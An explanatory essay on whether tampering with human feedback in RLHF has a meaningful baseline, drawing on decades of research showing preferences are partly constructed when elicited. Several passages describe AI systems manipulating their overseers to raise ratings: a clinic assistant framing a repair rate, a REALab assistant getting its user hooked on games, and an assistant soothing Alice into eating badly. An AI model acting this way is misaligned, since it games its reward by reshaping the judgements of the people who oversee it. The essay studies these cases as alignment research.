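# Whether human feedback has an uncorrupted baseline when preferences are constructed at elicitation

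## Human feedback, tampering and the idea of a baseline

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons and corrections that people, called overseers, give on an AI system's behaviour and that developers use to train or check the system. AI safety researchers worry that a system might get better ratings by changing its overseers without improving its work, which they call tampering. The term implies a baseline, meaning the judgement an overseer would have given without the tampering. But decades of psychology experiments suggest that people partly work out what they prefer while they are being asked, which makes it unclear what could serve as the baseline.

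In an invented case, an AI assistant drafts a plan for moving a clinic's patient records to a new database over one weekend. The overseer, who runs the clinic's office, gives the draft 4 out of 10. The assistant then explains that the old database will keep running for a month, so staff can switch back if something breaks, and that 95 per cent of the records will transfer without manual repair. The overseer raises her rating to 8. Both statements are true, and the month of overlap is a good reason to worry less. The 95 per cent figure is harder to assess, because "One record in twenty will need repair by hand" conveys the same fact and might have left her at 5. It is unclear whether the assistant informed her judgement or tampered with it.

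### From a comparison to a trained model

Her answer has consequences beyond the clinic if developers train on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model produce outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Human judgement matters most where nobody can write such a check, as with the clinic's plan.

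The preferences usually come from comparisons in which an overseer sees two outputs, A and B, for the same request and picks one. Some early projects used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint so that overseers could not declare a tie. They then trained the reward model only on which output the overseer preferred, so an overseer who barely leaned towards A and one who was certain of it produced the same training data.

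The reward model gives each output a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so overseers should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference counts, and equal scores give 0.5. To fit the reward model, the developers work backward from recorded choices to scores. For each choice, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the overseer picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. The developers adjust the reward model until the average penalty is as low as they can get it.

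This procedure doesn't record why an overseer picked A. If overseers more often pick explanations that quote the flattering percentage, those explanations get higher scores and the language model produces more of them, without anyone planning it.

The formula assumes that r exists before the choice is made. Lambert states this assumption openly, saying that each item has a latent strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. An earlier historical study, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), lists the premises that RLHF inherited from economics and control theory. The first is that human preferences exist at all, and the second is that all of them can be quantified and measured. But one can fit Bradley-Terry scores to any set of choices, including coin flips, so a reward model's scores are no evidence that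 the overseers had such scores too. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, while noting that people's preferences drift, even during a long labelling session.

### Tampering and informing

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. When the feedback comes from human judgement, the agent influences the people who give it so that their feedback becomes easier for the agent to satisfy. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. Without saying anything false, the assistant can get the user hooked on games, which makes the user's wants easier to predict and meet, and so raises the ratings.

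The definition already contains a baseline, because "easier" means easier than the feedback would otherwise have been. Read only as a test of effects, the definition is too broad. A clear explanation of a good plan also makes approval easier to get, and nobody wants to forbid that. We therefore need to distinguish tampering from informing, which means changing a person's judgement by giving relevant information or reasons in a way that people regard as legitimate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulation by language models, draws a similar line between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often works covertly and avoids deliberate scrutiny. In the clinic, a single sentence falls on both sides of that line. The repair rate is relevant information, but stating it as 95 per cent success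 instead of 5 per cent failure may sway the overseer without giving her any further reason.

Tampering is easier to identify when it works through false beliefs, because those can be checked against the facts. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, the researcher Scott Emmons describes a child who sweeps a mess under the furniture so that the parents think the room is clean. The parents could discover the mess by looking there. Similarly, if the assistant had invented the month of overlap, somebody could compare its claim with the actual schedule. But the overseer's rating also depends on how much risk to patient records a quick move is worth, and there is no similar fact to check that judgment against.

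Kumar and colleagues measure tampering in a simulated world where a baseline exists and feedback is stored in physical objects. For example, the distance between two blocks along one axis represents the current reward, and an agent can change it by pushing a block. The experimenters measure corruption as the gap between the value written to the blocks and the value later read from them, which they can do because the simulator has both. For people, there is no record of the written value. When Kumar and colleagues describe the personal assistant in the same formal terms, they replace the written value with the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". This phrase conflates what the user wanted earlier with what the user would want under better conditions. It is also circular, because it uses "manipulation" to define the standard for recognising manipulation. Kumar and colleagues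 concede near the start of the paper that tampering is tricky to define precisely, despite clear intuitions about particular cases.

### Three things a baseline can be

There are three candidate baselines. The prior baseline is the preference the overseer held before anyone asked. The no-AI baseline is the judgement she would have given if the AI had not acted on her. The reflective baseline is the judgement she would reach after good reflection.

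The Bradley-Terry formula suggests the prior baseline, since r is there before the question. In the clinic, that baseline might be the 4 out of 10. But the 4 is itself an answer, which she gave on a ten-point form just after reading a draft that the assistant wrote. Some evidence suggests that something fairly stable can underlie such answers. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to their earlier levels, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This offers some hope of recovering an earlier state by waiting. However, the earlier levels were also measured answers, and Simon et al. read the result as a sign that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand.

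The no-AI baseline has attracted more technical work because researchers can try to estimate it. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that predicts what feedback people would have given under a fixed, deliberately unintrusive course of behaviour, and they suggest that this may be a good indication of what a "non-manipulated user wants". Emmons describes a comparison policy that is used both to determine whether the AI caused an error in the human's beliefs and to set the level of error that people would have had anyway. Both approaches require only some fact, or some probability, about what the overseer would have said, so they don't depend on a stored preference.

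It is not obvious how much of the assistant's involvement to remove when defining a no-AI baseline. Without the assistant's explanation, the overseer might have asked a colleague in the IT department and given the draft a 6, but there would have been no draft to rate if the assistant were removed altogether. The no-AI baseline also counts the colleague's influence as clean because it came from a human, and counts the useful news about the month of overlap as a departure from the baseline.

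The reflective baseline fixes that last defect, since good reflection presumably includes learning about the overlap. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use a similar standard when they ask that changes in people's values under AI influence remain "reflectively endorsed", and Kumar and colleagues seem to have something similar in mind when they use the word "idealized". Suppose the overseer hears the repair rate stated both ways, watches a trial run of the switch back to the old database, sleeps on it and perhaps settles at 7. Somebody still has to decide which reflection counts as good, how long it lasts and who supplies the facts, and the assistant may well be the best-informed source.

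With these invented numbers, the explanation left her rating 4 points above the prior baseline, 2 above the no-AI baseline and 1 above the reflective one. By the reflective standard it helped her, because it moved her rating from 3 points away to 1. If reflection had instead led her to a rating of 3, because she came to see the harm a damaged allergy record can do, the same explanation would count as having misled her badly.

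### Preferences that the asking helps to make

All of this would be a matter of measurement if overseers had complete rankings in their heads, but *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, argues that for many decisions they do not. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, whereas the traditional theory assumes that she reads it off a stored ranking. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining the answer, including the question, its wording and order, the response format and the interface. The traditional theory depends on procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. Slovic compares this to weighing, where the same object comes out heavier whether two objects are set against each other on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. With preferences,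 people often choose one of two options but place a higher value on the other, a result known as preference reversal.

Slovic opens with a story, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

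A patient has a temperature before anyone measures it. Averaging more thermometer readings reduces random error, and although it won't correct a thermometer that always reads half a degree high, comparison with a better thermometer will reveal the bias. A preference constructed at elicitation has no earlier value against which to check the answers. Suppose overseers prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time when comparing them directly, but rate A higher only 27 per cent of the time when scoring each alone. Collecting more answers makes each percentage more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together. If developers pool equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the reward model gives A and B the same score, a tie that neither method produced. Kanwal and Tran make the strong general claim that elicitation is itself an intervention in how preferences form.

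Persistent disagreement between procedures cannot by itself show that a person had no preference beforehand, since two biased thermometers would also keep disagreeing about a real temperature. Equally, when a person's prices contradict her choices, Slovic declines to treat the choices as her true preference and the prices as the error. Other evidence is needed, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists four signs that a preference is more than a product of the occasion: it stays stable over time, survives equivalent rewordings, predicts what the person does, and fits with her related attitudes. A preference can show these signs to different degrees, and it can be partly constructed. The overseer already cares about patients before she sees the rating form, but she may well make up on the spot how many hours of disruption that concern is worth.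 Ghafouri and colleagues therefore treat constructed answers as partial signal and distinguish them from non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion on the question.

Slovic limits the claim that preferences are constructed to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that many comparisons in AI training, where one output is plainly better, probably rest on stable preferences. They are concerned with judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. Overseeing an AI's plans seems to belong with these hard cases, at least when a plan requires the overseer to make trade-offs she has never faced before.

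### A strong and a weak form of the question

Slovic asks of preferences that change with the method of elicitation, "in what sense do they exist?" A strong form of this doubt would make the idea of tampering with human feedback meaningless. Tampering with a judgement means moving it away from what it was, but a judgement constructed at elicitation did not exist beforehand, so there is no baseline to move it from. On this view, the assistant's explanation and the rating form are two of many influences on a judgement that has no undisturbed version.

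The argument is valid for the prior baseline when no part of the preference existed before elicitation. It does not apply to the no-AI baseline, because there can still be a fact about what preference the overseer would have constructed without the explanation. It also does not affect an account of tampering that considers only the method used and condemns lies or threats whatever the person wanted before.

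Medicine offers a partial precedent in an argument about informed consent by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, which Slovic reports. If a physician helps to construct a patient's preferences by informing her and laying out the options, then the physician cannot simply hand over neutral facts and leave the rest to the patient. MacLean holds that the physician should help to construct the preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, which is more demanding than the usual practice. His view assumes that good influence differs from bad, but not that the patient already had a preference. However, he offers no simple guidelines for telling good influence from bad, so the precedent suggests that the strong form is avoidable but does not show how to avoid it.

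The weak form says that there are several baselines, and that choosing one is a value judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue for it differently, starting from preferences that change over time. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food, then later makes such a request. In another version, the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. Alice ends up endorsing what happened, though she would have found it horrifying at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that when no single policy is best by both her earlier and later evaluations, deciding which evaluation counts is a normative choice, and that the mathematical description of the situation may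 not settle it.

The weak form is much harder to escape, and it is enough to cause problems. Two auditors could have the full transcript from the clinic and know exactly what the overseer would have said under every condition, yet still disagree about whether the assistant tampered, because one compares her 8 with the no-AI baseline and the other with the reflective one. More data would not resolve their disagreement. The choice of baseline would matter less when the verdict is the same under every baseline, for example if the assistant had concealed that the trial run failed. How common such cases are depends on how much of a judgement comes from the act of asking, which experiments can measure.

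## Laboratory experiments on how asking shapes preferences

Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists have measured how the way a question is asked affects the preferences people report, usually by asking the same people for the same preference in two ways. Bets suit this work well because the odds and payoffs are all there is to know about a bet, so neither way of asking can reveal new facts.

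### Choosing a bet and pricing it

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments using pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values, meaning the average payoff over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

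Of the 173 students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. If both answers came from one ranking, they would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare, and 83 per cent of the students never showed it. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they were not close to indifferent between the bets.

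Careless answers would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could explain their results. Their model assumes that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, regardless of how the question is asked, and answers wrongly with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. These three unknowns determine how often each combination of choice and price should occur. The observed frequencies imply that p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. At that maximum, p is one half and the two kinds of inconsistency should be equally common, but they made up 42.5 and 3.1 per cent of the answers.

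In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after long individual instruction. They saw each pair three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. Six still reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who three times chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. Each time he priced the safer bet at 400 points, the most he could win from it, and the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550.

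The experimenter can turn someone with such prices into a "money pump" by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He loses 150 points without playing either bet, and the cycle can start again. The experimenter pointed out the inconsistencies to eleven of the students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

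Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward for everything else. The safer bet needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot needs a lot and gets too little, so selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above their expected value. When choosing, people have no such starting point because they can compare the two bets feature by feature. One student explained that his valuation of a long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". The wording of the pricing question also mattered. When other students named the most they would pay for a bet, their prices for long shots fell to about the expected value and reversals became less common.

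The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' suspicion of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out, but the effect persisted. When participants chose the safer bet, their answers reversed 56 per cent of the time with no money at stake and 70 per cent of the time with money at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that patrons of a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences, for bets with negative as well as positive expected values.

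When a person chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, the reversal doesn't show which answer went wrong. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, tested this by adding a sum of cash. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenters then offer her each bet against $5 in cash. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she takes the safer bet over the $5, she underpriced the safer bet. If she prefers the long shot to the $5 and the $5 to the safer bet, her choices are circular. About a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices, and about two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

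The experiment shows only that choices among bets and cash mostly agree with one another. It doesn't show that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it, though that conclusion would suit anyone who trains AI systems on comparisons. Choosing also has biases of its own. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one with 500 expected deaths a year at a cost of $55 million and the other with 570 at $12 million. Two-thirds of respondents chose the programme with fewer deaths. Other respondents saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer deaths. When people choose, they seem to favour the consideration they find most important, because it is the easiest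 to defend. Filling in a matching amount makes them trade lives against money, and they don't obviously do it badly.

### Do markets uncover preferences or supply them?

Plott later defended stable preferences in a different way, with the *discovered preference hypothesis* he set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He accepts that people answer inconsistently when a task is new to them, but argues that with enough practice and incentive they find out what they want, and that their considered choices then reflect coherent preferences they had all along. If Plott is right, people's answers may be a good baseline once they have practised, even though their first answers are a poor one.

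Some of the evidence supports him. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had participants price bets in repeated auctions, and the reversals became less frequent and less lopsided over the session. People also usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, though this gap tends to shrink as they trade. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) gave people market experience as part of a field experiment, rather than just comparing experienced traders with beginners, and found that experience alone could remove the gap. In work by Chu and Chu (1990), participants who lost money to a money pump quickly learned to avoid reversals, including on new bets.

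Plott's hypothesis is that practice leads people towards their own preferences, and the best candidate for an explanation is that mistakes cost money. Suppose a seller values a bet at £4 but asks £6. If the market price is £5, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £3, she wouldn't have wanted to sell anyway, so her exaggerated figure costs her nothing. Markets therefore correct only people whose stated and true values fall on opposite sides of the price, mostly those whose true values lie near it.

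But her ask would also fall towards £5 if she had no firm value in mind and took the price as a hint. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, call this alternative *shaping*, and found direct evidence of it in repeated auctions for lotteries. They studied the gap between buying and selling prices, but shaping could also explain why reversals fade. In the auctions that Grether and Cox used, the second-lowest ask set the price, so everyone saw a price below what most sellers had asked. Sellers who moved towards it lowered their asks, and they could lower them much further for long shots than for safer bets, whose possible prices lie in a narrow band. Reversals would then become rarer without anyone discovering anything about their own preferences. Grether and Cox's participants did adjust their asks towards earlier prices.

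Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) varied the pricing rule in repeated auctions with ten people. When the second-highest or second-lowest offer set the price, buyers raised their offers for a coffee mug over the rounds and sellers lowered theirs, and the gap between them closed. When the ninth offer set the price, buyers lowered their offers and sellers raised theirs. The pricing rule does not change what a mug is worth to someone, so at least one of these trends did not come from people discovering its value.

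Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) then tested reversals with the bias in the price removed, in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven, used the middle offer as the market price, and repeated each auction six times. The safer bet gave an 81 per cent chance of £4, and the riskier bet a 19 per cent chance of £18. After the auctions, each student chose between the two bets. The table compares that choice with the student's first and last valuations.

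| Valuation | Round | Chose the safer bet, valued the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, valued the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling | 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying | 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying | 6 | 41 | 12 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as others had found, and the gap in market prices was no longer statistically significant by the sixth round. Preference reversals did not decline with it. In selling, they became somewhat less concentrated in one direction, but their total went from 59 to 61, and in buying almost nothing changed. Six rounds may be too few. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer gave people more trading experience in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (2009). The usual reversal eventually disappeared, but the opposite reversal then became predominant. They also found little sign that bids followed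 earlier prices, and strong signs that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes. This counts against shaping as a complete explanation, but it gives Plott's view little support.

*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that a market can preserve an arbitrary influence. Each participant owned an identical lottery ticket, with a 95 per cent chance of £1 and a 5 per cent chance of £50. Before trading, participants picked from a list the price range they thought another group would arrive at. Some lists started with "£20 or more" and had high figures in the middle, while others started with "£1.00–£2.00" and had low figures in the middle. Both kinds of list covered every possible price, so neither indicated what the ticket was worth to its owner. In the first round, the median participant with the high list turned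 down offers of up to £10.05, compared with £5.40 for the low list.

Eight rounds of trading reduced the effect but did not remove it. The average market price fell from £10.19 to £6.33 in the high groups and from £6.90 to £4.38 in the low ones, narrowing the difference by about 40 per cent. Isoni and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated, with less certainty, that the two prices would settle more than £1.50 apart. They regard the idea that preferences are completely malleable as "too extreme", and the partial convergence supports that view. Still, someone who saw only the eighth round would have found a fairly steady price in each market and no sign of the lists that had helped to set it. Overseers who see one another's ratings could settle on a common standard in the same way, so their agreement alone would not show that they held that standard beforehand.

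### One outcome, two descriptions

In framing experiments, researchers keep the response format constant and change only the description. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first.

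Some readers may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, which makes the certain option better than saving exactly 200. The framing effect disappeared in his experiments when the text said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also made the wording exact but still found a framing effect, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the effect.

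The idea of a reflective baseline depends partly on how people respond when they see both versions of a question. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) includes an email exchange in which Kahneman described some informal observations. One concerned a person who arrives at a theatre and finds that she has lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash. Many people would not buy another ticket after losing the first, but would buy one after losing the cash. When they considered the lost ticket first, they often changed their minds after considering the lost cash and decided to buy. When they considered the lost cash first, they still chose to buy after considering the lost ticket. Kahneman inferred that people recognise one of the two answers as closer to what they really think.

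In the disease problem, by contrast, people who had given conflicting answers were dumbfounded, and neither version seemed to them more revealing than the other. "Preference is gone", Kahneman wrote. Sugden doubts that people have the true self Kahneman appeals to, or that they would identify it consistently. But even on Kahneman's account, reflection yields a baseline only when a person can say which of her answers to keep, and for some pairs of descriptions she can't.

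### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, examines how people's answers may be consistent with one another yet depend on an arbitrary number, a problem that is harder to notice than conflicting answers. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay, and could be required to buy at or below that price. Students with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the lowest fifth.

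The same students compared products consistently. Nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a less valuable accessory, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. A researcher who saw only one student's prices would find them sensible relative to each other and have no reason to suspect that the digits had influenced them.

Social security numbers are a contrived prompt, and students may not know what a keyboard costs, so another experiment used an unpleasant noise, played through headphones, that had no market price. After hearing a sample, some participants said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then named the payments they would require for different durations. Both groups asked for steadily more as the noise got longer, but those who had started from 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who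 had started from 10 asked for about 40. The first number kept its influence even after the experimenters introduced others. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec concluded that people don't know how much an unfamiliar experience is worth to them but do know that more of it should cost more, so their later answers stay consistent with the level set by their first.

In a later study, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006), the same three researchers found that the way a question was asked could even affect whether people saw an experience as good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When both groups then learned that the reading was free, about a third of the first group wanted to attend, compared with fewer than a tenth of the second.

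Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing effects this large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled the available studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate average effect. An arbitrary number therefore probably does influence valuations, but one should not expect a threefold difference in price. Isoni and colleagues' price lists had a somewhat stronger effect than random digits, perhaps because a list of plausible prices, unlike a social security number, feels like a hint.

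Consistency tests compare a person's answers with each other, so they can't detect a shift that affects all the answers equally, whatever its size. Suppose an overseer is told with her first plan of the day that such plans usually score 8, and she then rates twenty plans in a sensible order around 8. Her ratings would be reliable, transitive and easy for a reward model to predict. The shift has no effect if developers train only on the order of her ratings within that session, but it does if they compare her ratings with another person's or use a pass mark of 7.

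### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested people's knowledge of what they had just chosen, which seems harder to manipulate than a price. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three trials he used a card trick to hand them the other one.

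Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps immediately, and no more than about a quarter even when later claims of suspicion are counted. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for real choices. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

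Participants may still have had a real preference for one face, usually by a small margin, and then lost track of it through a failure of memory or attention. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment and added an interview for some choices. Before showing the photograph, a trained interviewer helped participants recall step by step how they had decided. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps for these choices. This suggests that people can have better access to their own decisions than the original experiment suggests, but they need help to use it, and most elicitation procedures don't provide that help.

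Faces matter little to most participants, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. People filled in a survey on a clipboard, rating how far they agreed with each statement. When they turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath, so a person who had agreed that an action was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was permissible. Of 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the new position. The same group tried a similar trick shortly before the Swedish election of 2010 and reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) that voters caught at most 22 per cent of the altered answers on a political questionnaire. Researchers have since tried swaps on people who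 rate AI outputs.

Accepting a swapped answer can change what people say afterwards, which would be unexpected if they accepted it only out of politeness. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered participants' answers on political issues and asked about the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Their attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the position than among those who only confirmed it.

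These experiments are more encouraging about a baseline than they first look. The researchers recorded each person's answer before giving her false feedback, so they can measure how far the feedback moved her. A record made before an intervention can serve as a baseline even if the person made up her answer on the spot, although it shows only where she started, not whether she was right.

### Choosing as a cause of liking

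An honest choice can also change the preference it is meant to reveal. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Jack Brehm (1956) had women students rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio, choose one of two to keep, and then rate all eight again. On average, the chosen product's rating rose and the rejected one's fell, most clearly when their initial ratings had been close. Brehm proposed that giving up an attractive option is uncomfortable, and that people relieve the discomfort by deciding they didn't want the option much.

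Psychologists ran variations on this experiment for half a century before *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out a flaw in the design. Because ratings are noisy, they can shift after a choice even when preferences stay the same. Suppose a student's stable liking is 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the radio, but she happens to rate both at 5 the first time. The experimenter, who wants a close pair, offers her these two, and she takes the toaster because she likes it better. Her next ratings are on average 5.5 and 4.5, so the chosen product has gained half a point and the rejected one has lost half a point, although her liking for them hasn't changed. Her choice reflected an existing preference that the first ratings had missed and the second ratings, on average, picked up.

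Chen and Risen backed the argument with a control group that rated the products twice and chose only afterwards. A choice cannot affect ratings that came before it, yet these ratings also spread apart in favour of the product that people went on to choose. Part of the spread that Brehm's successors measured was therefore not a change of preference, and the older studies cannot show how large that part was.

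Researchers responded with designs in which choices could not reveal prior preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read and asked them to pick one by feel. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols. Participants still rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer made the selection for them. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies with adequate controls and found an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but well above zero.

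Choice blindness offers another check, because the flaw that Chen and Risen found would work against the effect there. If a person picks face A, her choice is evidence that she liked A better, so if her later ratings catch up with that preference, they should favour A. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues found that people who accepted a swap later shifted their preference towards face B, which they had rejected but believed they had chosen. The preference seems to change because of what people believe they chose. That belief is easy to supply from outside, for example by an assistant that reminds its user of what she "has always preferred".

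### How people put a preference together

None of these experiments suggests that people make up preferences from nothing. Slovic argues in his 1995 review that people bring real concerns to the question, and that the question affects how much each concern counts. A price is an amount of money, so pricing draws attention to the amounts in a bet. Psychologists call this *compatibility* between the response and the feature, and it also occurs without gambling. In the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, people usually chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but usually put a higher price on the $2,500. In a straight choice, as in the road-safety example, the most important feature counts for more, which is called the *prominence effect*.

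Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, put more emphasis on effort. They think people have several strategies and choose one according to how accurate it would be for the task and how much work it would take. For example, someone choosing between two flats might give the commute a weight of 0.5, the rent 0.3 and the size 0.2. She scores the first flat 9, 3 and 4 out of 10 on these, and the second 6, 7 and 7. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, the first flat gets 6.2 and the second 6.5, so she takes the second. This requires six multiplications and four additions before she can compare the totals. If she is in a hurry, she may look only at the commute, which takes one comparison, and take the first.

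Payne, Bettman and Johnson tested this idea by hiding each piece of information in a box on a computer screen, which participants opened with a mouse. Under time pressure, people opened fewer boxes and tended to compare the options on one feature at a time. The person in the example has the same weights and the same opinion of each flat in both cases, but she constructs the decision, and the deadline helps determine which flat she prefers. On this account, an interface that makes an overseer compare twenty long answers in an hour would not only add noise but also favour answers that do well on whichever quality she checks first.

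Itamar Simonson produced some of the best evidence that preferences are constructed, but in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) he argued that researchers had come to overlook *inherent preferences*, lasting dispositions to like some things more than others, which a person may have before encountering those things. A shopper who sees a soft, a medium and a firm pillow may take the medium one only because it lies between the others, and would have bought something else from a different selection. But how well she sleeps on it doesn't depend on what else was on the shelf, so she could be wrong about her own preference and later discover the mistake.

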